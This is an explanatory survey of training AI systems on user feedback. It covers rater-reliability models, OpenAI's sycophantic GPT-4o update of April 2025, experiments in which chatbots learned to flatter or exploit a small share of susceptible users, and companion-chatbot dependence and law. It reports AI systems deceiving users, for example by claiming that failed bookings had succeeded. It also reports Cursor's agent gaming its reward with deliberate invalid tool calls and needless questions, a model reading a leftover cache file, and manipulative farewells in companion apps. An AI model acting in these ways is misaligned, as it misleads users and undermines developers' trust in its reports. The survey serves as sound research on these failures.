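In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each data annotator mistakes one answer for another, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still compares its own method with theirs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly models carelessness in preference labels, by assuming that an annotator judges some examples properly and chooses at random for the others. Random choices mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but deliberate falsehoods all skew it in the same direction, so a filter designed for careless annotators may not catch hostile ones.

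Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, allow for both. They extend the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons by giving each rater a reliability β:

probability of preferring A to B = σ( β·(r(A) − r(B)) )

An ideal rater has a reliability β of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who consistently works against the true ranking has −1. If A's true score is two points higher than B's, these raters prefer A 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. The method estimates the scores and reliabilities together, without test questions whose answers are known in advance. Shejole and colleagues report that it is robust to spammers and adversaries. It can still learn from an adversary's ratings by reversing them when β is negative.

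As *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) discusses, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities if every score and every reliability changes sign, so the ratings alone cannot show whether most raters are honest and a few are lying, or the reverse. The paper's method starts by weighting all raters equally, so the larger side sets the direction, and it assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. When that was true, the method found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. The researchers also used it to train agents on simulated control tasks, but not to train chatbots.

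Hosseini and colleagues also point out that such methods judge a rater against whatever ranking the model has learned so far. A similar problem arose with the gaslight trolls, who were half of the users but supplied every label on one kind of message. So an honest majority overall may not be enough if a dishonest group supplies most of the labels on a particular subject.

A deeper problem is that preferences may not have a right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which weights a language model's training by how reliable each annotator seems, assumes that a true preference lies behind the conflicting labels. This is reasonable when people are judging whether a reply makes sense, but much less so for a contested moral question, where a minority with a consistent view of its own would look unreliable. A method that flips hostile ratings might even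 count these people's sincere ratings as votes for the opposite view.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) relies on a similar assumption. It proposes a way to find malicious voters on public sites that rank chatbots, assuming that honest users have similar preferences and malicious ones depart from them. That may be safe enough for overall judgements of quality, but such a filter would penalise users with unusual tastes.

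Filtering can also change the result a great deal. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many labels do not express a real preference. If so, removing them might be an improvement. But a change this large gives whoever sets the filter considerable influence over what the model learns to treat as harmful.

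Researchers who work with real chat logs often use cruder filters. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) started from about a million public conversations and removed 5,777 accounts that kept sending the same template. It then excluded people who used the model mainly to process inputs for a program, or to try to break its safety rules, rather than as a personal assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* dropped users with more than 100 conversations, because many of them were probably programs, and used a language model to pick out users who gave meaningful feedback. These filters remove automated accounts and some obvious abuse, but they do not check whether an ordinary-looking user is rating honestly.

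Friendliness is also a poor sign that a user is harmless. Liu and colleagues found that the user messages in their chat logs that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on users' follow-up messages, found misleading negative feedback, in which a user complains after a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Such a user may be sincere and may rate everything else sensibly, so a trust score based on their record would probably let the complaint through.

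## User approval as a training reward

The best-known failure of training on user feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users liked, so users could change ChatGPT without any plan or ill will, just by pressing thumbs-up under answers that pleased them. A filter for dishonest ratings would probably not have prevented the failure, because nothing suggests that the ratings were dishonest.

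### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, staff watching the early reactions could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

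OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer post on 2 May, it explained that it tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

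OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither post includes the weights of the reward signals, a description of what the primary signal measured, or an experiment that removed one change at a time. The account is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in behavior came from the thumbs ratings.

The faults got through review even though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's offline tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, as did the A/B test, its trial with a small number of users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI chose to follow the good results from users over the testers' impressions.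 It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such behavioural problems block a launch.

### How a small weight can reverse a ranking

A simple calculation shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the developer scores each answer as follows:

total reward = main + w × approval

Suppose the reward is main + w × approval, where main is the primary score, approval measures how much users like the answer, and w is the weight on approval. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on main and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.3 on main but trails by 0.7 on approval, so the flattering answer earns the higher reward when 0.7w exceeds 0.3, or when w is above about 0.43.

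Training does not simply switch from one answer to the other at that point, because of the penalty β for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the model that best satisfies the objective gives them in a ratio of e to the power of (difference in total reward ÷ β). With β at 0.1, the results are:

| Weight w | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Odds in the trained model |
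|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 20 to 1 for honest |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 2.5 to 1 for honest |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.6 to 1 for flattering |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 55 to 1 for flattering |

Two changes that are harmless separately can also flip the ranking when combined. With w at 0.3, the honest answer still scores higher. If the developer instead leaves approval out and multiplies the main score by 0.6, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.42. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.66. This is one way OpenAI could have tested each change alone and found nothing wrong.

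The threshold also varies by question, because it equals the honest answer's lead on the main score divided by the flattering answer's lead on approval. If the main score barely distinguishes the two answers, say 1.0 against 0.95, the ranking flips when w is only about 0.07. So a modest weight on approval would first change answers to personal questions, where quality is hard to score. It might leave answers in mathematics and programming almost unchanged, so tests that concentrate on those subjects might miss the change.

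### How much people prefer agreement

On average, users seem to prefer flattering answers by a much smaller margin than the calculation assumes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored the answers in three sets of human preference labels by how far each agreed with the user. The set most like ChatGPT's ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different models. In that set, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest.

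In other words, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time when the two differed. In the earlier example of direct preference optimisation, a similar split of 60–40 became odds of 58 to 1 in the ideal model, so a weak preference is not very reassuring if training optimises for it strongly. But agreeing is often correct, and people may have chosen an agreeable answer for some other reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clear preference for agreement even when the user's factual claim was valid. They point out that such cases could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

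The results for mistaken users are more worrying, though they vary widely. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries compared answers for a study of diverse values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The people, questions and instructions all differed between the two datasets, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. The contrast does suggest that a developer can get labels that reward flattery less by changing whom it asks and how.

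Using another language model as the judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In the same study, the researchers looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model using judges that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

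Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenge the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models at each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The evidence on earlier stages is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found sycophancy in models that had undergone neither kind of training, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

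These results do not rule out user approval as a cause of the GPT‑4o update's sycophancy. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary preference training on fixed datasets, whereas OpenAI added live users' ratings to a mixture of rewards that had been limiting sycophancy. Both accounts could be right if models acquire the tendency early and a reward for approval then amplifies it. The study does weaken the assumption that removing user ratings would eliminate sycophancy.

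Findings by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also support OpenAI's remark about memory. When they placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. This was their largest effect, and it required no further training.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy persisted after OpenAI withdrew the update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. A small upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

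In Anthropic's own automated audit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly better than Opus 5, averaging 1.60 compared with 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, with roughly 4,000 investigations per model (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026). But averages can hide large differences between subjects. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A developer would struggle to score an honest answer above a pleasing one on these subjects.

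A test that only checks whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure would miss social sycophancy, which *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as excessive protection of the image that users want to have of themselves. A model can protect that image without endorsing any false statement. In the *ELEPHANT* results, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises them, 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from either party's side, the models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

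None of these studies isolates the effect of training on live users' approval. They measure sycophancy in finished models, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training rewards for anyone to determine its cause.

### Learning which users to exploit

A model could also behave well with most people and badly with a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether rewarding approval can produce this by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They mainly used Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations, with another language model supplying the users' reactions. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method for learning from single verdicts,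 and used the updated chatbot in the next round.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in at least some circumstances. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage violence or drug use when the user wanted encouragement. In political conversations, it learned to agree even with extreme views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

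In the booking task, the chatbot deceived users. It tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would give up on it.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only a small share would reward harmful encouragement, and the background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even without being explicitly told that these users were gullible, as long as something else in the background information distinguished them.

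The other 98% of users don't outvote the susceptible 2%, because the two groups are rating different answers. Suppose susceptible users give harmful encouragement an approval score of 0.9 and sound advice 0.2, while everyone else gives them 0.1 and 0.8. If the chatbot had to answer everyone in the same way, sound advice would average 0.788 and harmful encouragement 0.116. If it can tell the groups apart, giving harmful encouragement only to the 2% raises average approval from 0.788 to 0.802. A developer could easily overlook such a small rise in an A/B test. Within the susceptible users' conversations, however, harmful encouragement scores 0.7 higher than sound advice, so training there strongly favours it.

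Williams and colleagues note that this is harder with paid annotators, because the model generally has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn what pleases annotators on average but cannot adapt to one annotator's weaknesses. It can get more information about a user from their messages and stored memories.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after this training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as before training. The tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, so they resembled conversations with the other 98% of users. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to change how it treated susceptible users.

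The researchers also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it made the deception subtler. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

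The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the conversations about whether to try something harmful, where users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Real people may also reveal their weaknesses less clearly than the background descriptions did. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by 2026 standards. The results are good evidence that a simple training method can find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Williams and colleagues add that some real users may reward harmful behaviour on purpose, though the results do not depend on anyone doing so.

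### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor continually trains its coding agent, Composer, on interactions with real users. In each five-hour cycle, it releases the updated model only if automatic tests, including its own CursorBench, find no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of data to make progress.

The March 2026 post reports slightly more lasting edits and slightly fewer dissatisfied follow-ups for Composer 1.5, whose delay before responding also fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample size or margin of error, and does not specify whether the changes in edits and follow-ups are relative or in percentage points. The gains are encouraging, but too small and too briefly described to show how much the method can achieve.

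The agent also learned to game its reward in two ways. One involved the tools it calls, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a negative reward. Training discouraged ordinary failures but not these deliberate invalid calls, so the calls probably became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

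The other trick was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and the agent received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted the agent to ask some questions, as a careful programmer would when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

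Leaving an option unpenalized can be reasonable. In the simplified reward scheme for Cursor's suggestion model, showing nothing earned zero, which taught the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. A user loses little when an editor makes no suggestion, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug loses more when it responds with a broken tool call or an unnecessary question.

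Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk when training on live use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will not put up with cheating. They say that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. That is true, but in both of Cursor's examples the reward failed to capture what users want. By the company's own account, it was monitoring that caught the excess of questions.

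Cursor's later publications focus on simulated work. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real coding sessions, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. The model still picked up odd habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To correct particular mistakes, the developers insert a short hint where the model went wrong and train it to behave as though it had seen the hint. Models also game rewards in simulations, where there are no users to please. In one synthetic task, the model recovered deleted information from a leftover cache file instead of working out the solution.

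Neither document reports new results from the five-hour loop. But live use avoids one weakness of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment.

### Why code is easier to judge

In all of these cases, a developer rewarded a reaction that usually goes with a good answer, and the model learned other ways to get that reaction. Users only partly determine how this training changes the model's values. Their ratings set the direction of the change, but the developer decides how much those ratings count and what else counts against them. ChatGPT's users presumably liked agreeable answers just as much in March 2025 as in April, but OpenAI changed how it used their ratings.

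Users' reactions are more useful for training when the task is coding. A programmer can run the code and, if it fails, will probably delete it or complain, both of which count against the model. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By contrast, someone who receives praise for a bad business plan may press thumbs-up at once and discover the mistake a year later, when no one connects it with the rating. People also can't easily correct for flattery by remembering that it came from an AI. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 study in *Science*, knowing this about an answer did not protect people from its influence on their judgements.

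Whether the task is code or conversation matters less than whether the person giving feedback can find out how good the answer was before the developer records their reaction. Whether a ticket exists is as clear a fact as whether a program runs, but the simulated booking assistant was still rewarded for lying because users could not check this before giving feedback. Code can also contain a security flaw that its user never notices, so the edit stays in place and a reward based on lasting edits counts it as a success.

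Waiting longer for feedback should therefore help, and after the GPT‑4o incident OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. In conversation, a longer period also gives the model more time to influence the person who will judge it. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot may report great satisfaction with it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to test this.

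## Companion chatbots shaped by a single user

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. In the cases so far, the worry was mostly that some users could change a system for everybody else. Companion companies want each user to change the system, but mostly only for that user. This makes a companion a less attractive target for trolls. But the person who trains the companion is also the person it influences, and that person may be lonely or unwell.

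### How a companion comes to fit one person

A company can fit a companion to one person without changing the underlying model. It can add stored memories and a written persona to the text the model reads before each reply. The persona describes the character's age, temperament and relationship to the user. The company can also generate several candidate replies and use a scoring model to choose among them. Fine-tuning instead trains a separate version of the model on one user's conversations.

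Microsoft's XiaoIce is the best documented of the large companions. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a fixed persona for each platform. On the Chinese service WeChat, the persona is a reliable, affectionate and funny 18-year-old girl. A separate profile of each user records details such as age, interests and occupation. For each message, the system collects up to 400 replies from stored conversations, up to 400 sentences from sources such as lectures and news articles, and up to 20 new replies from a neural network. A ranking model scores these candidates on how well they fit the conversation, the persona and what the system has inferred about the user. The system then picks at random from those that score above a threshold.

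People labelled the examples that trained this ranking model, giving the highest scores to empathetic replies that were likely to keep the conversation going. Zhou and colleagues describe one ranking model for all users, so XiaoIce seems to adapt to each person through the profile rather than by learning from that person's ratings.

Chai Research, which runs a similar app, did use its customers' reactions to rank replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used 50 million partial conversations to train a reward model. They tried three signals: whether the user kept talking, whether they asked for a different reply, and star ratings. The chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Here too,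 all users shared a single reward model.

Replika tells users that they can teach their companion by voting on its messages or marking them as funny, offensive or meaningless. According to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?*, conversation and feedback also build up context and "personalized memories". The company does not explain how a vote changes later replies. Replika might use votes to re-rank candidate replies, as Chai did, to alter the stored notes, or only to train a shared model.

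Character.AI lets users create their own characters. In May 2025, it gave all users a way to write down key facts for a character to remember (Wang, 2025, *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*). Paying subscribers already had automatic memories. These features do not show whether a user's ratings also affect the replies that user receives.

None of these accounts describes fine-tuning a separate model for each user, so such fine-tuning remains an assumption. It is not needed to explain what users notice, because a persona and good notes can make a shared model seem quite personal.

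### Personalisation with a limit

A system can learn one person's tastes from little data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat each user's reward as a weighted mix of reward functions shared by all users. They estimated the weights from 10 responses per user, and in human evaluations the resulting answers beat GPT‑4o's default answers 67% of the time. But *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify that person's more extreme preferences.

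Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed limits at three levels. Governments would set restrictions that nobody could change, companies would add their own, and users would adjust the system within whatever room remained. This is a policy framework without equations, but a simple formula captures much of the idea:

rᵢ(x, y) = r(x, y) + dᵢ(x, y), with −b ≤ dᵢ(x, y) ≤ b

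Here r is the shared reward for giving reply y in conversation x, dᵢ is the personal adjustment for user i, and b is the limit on the size of that adjustment. The adjustment can raise one reply's score by at most b and lower another's by at most b, so a user can reverse the shared ranking of two replies only if their shared scores are less than 2b apart.

The table shows invented scores for three choices with b set at 0.3. In each case the user's feedback is as strong as the limit allows.

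| Reply the shared reward favours | Reply the user favours | Shared scores | Scores after adjustment | Does the user get their way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite greeting | A teasing greeting | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Yes |
| "Go and see your friends tonight" | "Stay in and talk to me" | 0.70 and 0.25 | 0.40 and 0.55 | Yes |
| "Ask your doctor first" | "Stop taking your medicine" | 0.90 and −1.00 | 0.60 and −0.70 | No |

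The limit works well for the first and third choices. Under the training assumptions from the earlier flattery example, the advice to see a doctor remains about 440,000 times as likely as the dangerous reply. A company might still prefer to block such a reply outright, and *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model to do this.

The second choice is much harder. No single message that keeps a lonely person at home is obviously dangerous, so the shared reward may penalize each one only slightly. A smaller b would prevent the reversal but would also rule out some harmless differences in style. Limiting each reply also does not limit the total effect of a thousand replies that lean the same way.

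### Replika's change in February 2023

A company can override what a user has taught a companion, and this can be painful for the user, as it was with Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The developer then removed erotic roleplay worldwide, and companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, it let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

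*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The number of posts containing terms from a mental-health dictionary rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The shift towards negative posts was much larger than in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

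These comparisons make it likely that the removal caused the reaction on the forums. They cannot show how common distress was among all Replika users, because people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most. Automated counts of emotion are also rough. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

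The same paper reports an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their own companion. On a 100-point scale, their expected mourning averaged 51 if the companion turned cold, 39 if it turned cold but they could restore the old version, and 8 if it stayed the same. The participants were predicting their reactions to an imagined event, but their answers agree with what people wrote on Reddit. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a later analysis of 30 disruptions to companions across several platforms, which found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress and grief, and in suicide-related posts.

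A limit on personalisation is much easier to impose at the start than after people have become attached. Replika advises users whose companion seems different after an update to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again. That may work when an update only changes the topics a companion brings up, but it could not have worked in February 2023, because the company had removed the behaviour users wanted back.

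### Well-being and dependence

People also grieve for things that were good for them, so distress at losing a companion does not prove that having one was harmful. The Replika users in a survey of 101 people by De Freitas and colleagues felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. The evidence on whether such relationships leave people better or worse off is mixed.

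Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text or one of two voices) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or free). On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or another outside influence could explain both changes.

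People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this does not show that the extra time caused the harm. Someone having a bad month, for example, may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. Conversation topics were assigned at random, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked freely.

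For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later and to tell it personal things. Those who remained heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companions displace human contact. Their results fit that interpretation, but the indirect associations with well-being were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation. They also measured later engagement, human contact and later well-being in the same survey, so people may instead have turned to the chatbot after their social lives worsened. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that assigned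 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

The strongest evidence on how a companion's behaviour affects attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a Llama model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included showing emotion, joking and taking an interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

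In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people's sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose faster. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking something and wanting it, which also occurs in some addictions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

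Two of the findings complicate the case for personal limits. Moderate warmth produced both the highest ratings and the most attachment, while extreme warmth put people off, so a limit that excluded only extreme behaviour could leave a companion at the level that creates the most attachment. Giving the model access to a person's earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, so warmth mattered more than memory in this trial.

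### When the companion influences its trainer

A user shapes a companion by what they say, rate and ignore, and the companion also shapes the user. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that people learn which phrasings work and get used to a chatbot's style, and the chatbot then adapts to the changed user. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) noticed something like this with Day, a companion-like chatbot. Short replies led Day to ask for more, clear limits made it drop a subject, and users learned when to take the lead. One participant said she felt "dragged" along at Day's pace.

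Training usually assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the system learns them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that this assumption fails when a person and an AI system influence each other over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem with a reward that depends on the person's current preferences, θ. The reward Rθ(s, a, s′) is the value that someone with preferences θ places on an action a that turns situation s into s′. If the companion's action also changes θ, the same outcome can have one value under the old preferences and another under the new ones.

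Suppose Maya likes to chat with a companion chatbot occasionally. If it encourages her to see friends, this preference doesn't change, and she rates its conversations 6 out of 10. If it encourages her to rely on it, after six months she wants to talk every night and rates its conversations 9, though she would have rated them 3 by her original preferences. A system that maximises the ratings she gives will encourage reliance, because 9 is higher than 6. If it instead scores conversations by her original preferences, it will encourage her to see friends, because 6 is higher than 3.

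A user's original preferences are not always a better guide than the changed ones. Following them could stop a companion from helping a shy person learn to enjoy parties, because that person dislikes parties now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight possible objectives and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Choosing a better objective therefore doesn't remove the need for someone to judge which changes in a person are acceptable.

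A developer can trust approval from a lonely or distressed user as evidence that a reply was kind or made them feel understood, but not that another hour with the companion will help, because the user is a poor judge of that in the moment. If the developer discarded these users' ratings, the system would learn only from people who are doing well. Feeling understood may also help them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experimental work in which companions temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard.

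The common signals all measure something narrower than well-being. Replika sometimes asks whether a conversation makes the user feel better, the same or worse, which measures mood at that moment. A thumbs-up measures liking. Conversation length and return visits may measure wanting, which in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew while liking faded. Zhou and colleagues judged XiaoIce by the average number of turns in a conversation, measured over one to six months so that tricks with only a brief effect would not count. This protects against dull replies that prolong one conversation and drive people away later, but not against a companion that people keep returning to because they have become dependent on it.

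Chai's simplest labelling scheme counted a chatbot's reply as engaging only if the user answered it. "It's late, get some sleep" would therefore be labelled unengaging whenever the user took the advice. Training on this label could teach a companion to make it hard for users to say goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit that found manipulative farewells, such as appeals to guilt, in five of six major companion apps. The audit also found that these tactics increased engagement, but it does not show whether the apps learned them from users or their designers wrote them in.

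A personal reward model makes the problem worse. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot had to learn which few users would reward harmful encouragement. A companion that learned only from one person's approval would not need to tell users apart. If that person rewarded harmful behaviour, other people's ratings would count against it only through the shared part of the reward.

A distressed user's approval seems a reasonable signal for a companion's tone and choice of topics, but a bad one for how much the companion encourages the user to rely on it. The company should set that level of encouragement itself, using evidence about how people fare over months. This would be somewhat paternalistic, but a company that trains on conversation length has also decided how much reliance to encourage, in its own favour.

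### What the law limits

American law sets a few fixed requirements and otherwise leaves companies free to personalise. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, defines a companion partly by its use of remembered preferences to personalise conversations, but does not restrict that personalisation. Companies must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human.

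California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, companies must also provide reminders to take a break and take measures against sexually explicit material. Legislators removed an earlier provision against giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement.

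Both laws require or forbid certain replies whatever the user prefers, which puts them in the first of the three levels that Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023. Neither limits the size of the personal adjustment in the formula, so a companion could comply with both and still learn to keep an adult at home.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the American laws by barring providers from designing services to replace social contact or create dependence. It also required providers to act when users showed signs of dependence. A rule of this kind could cover the companion that keeps someone at home, but enforcement would be difficult if the company had only sought longer conversations and the model had learned this behavior in training as a way to prolong them.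 The draft also required providers to get separate consent from users before training models on their conversations.

### Leaks into the shared system

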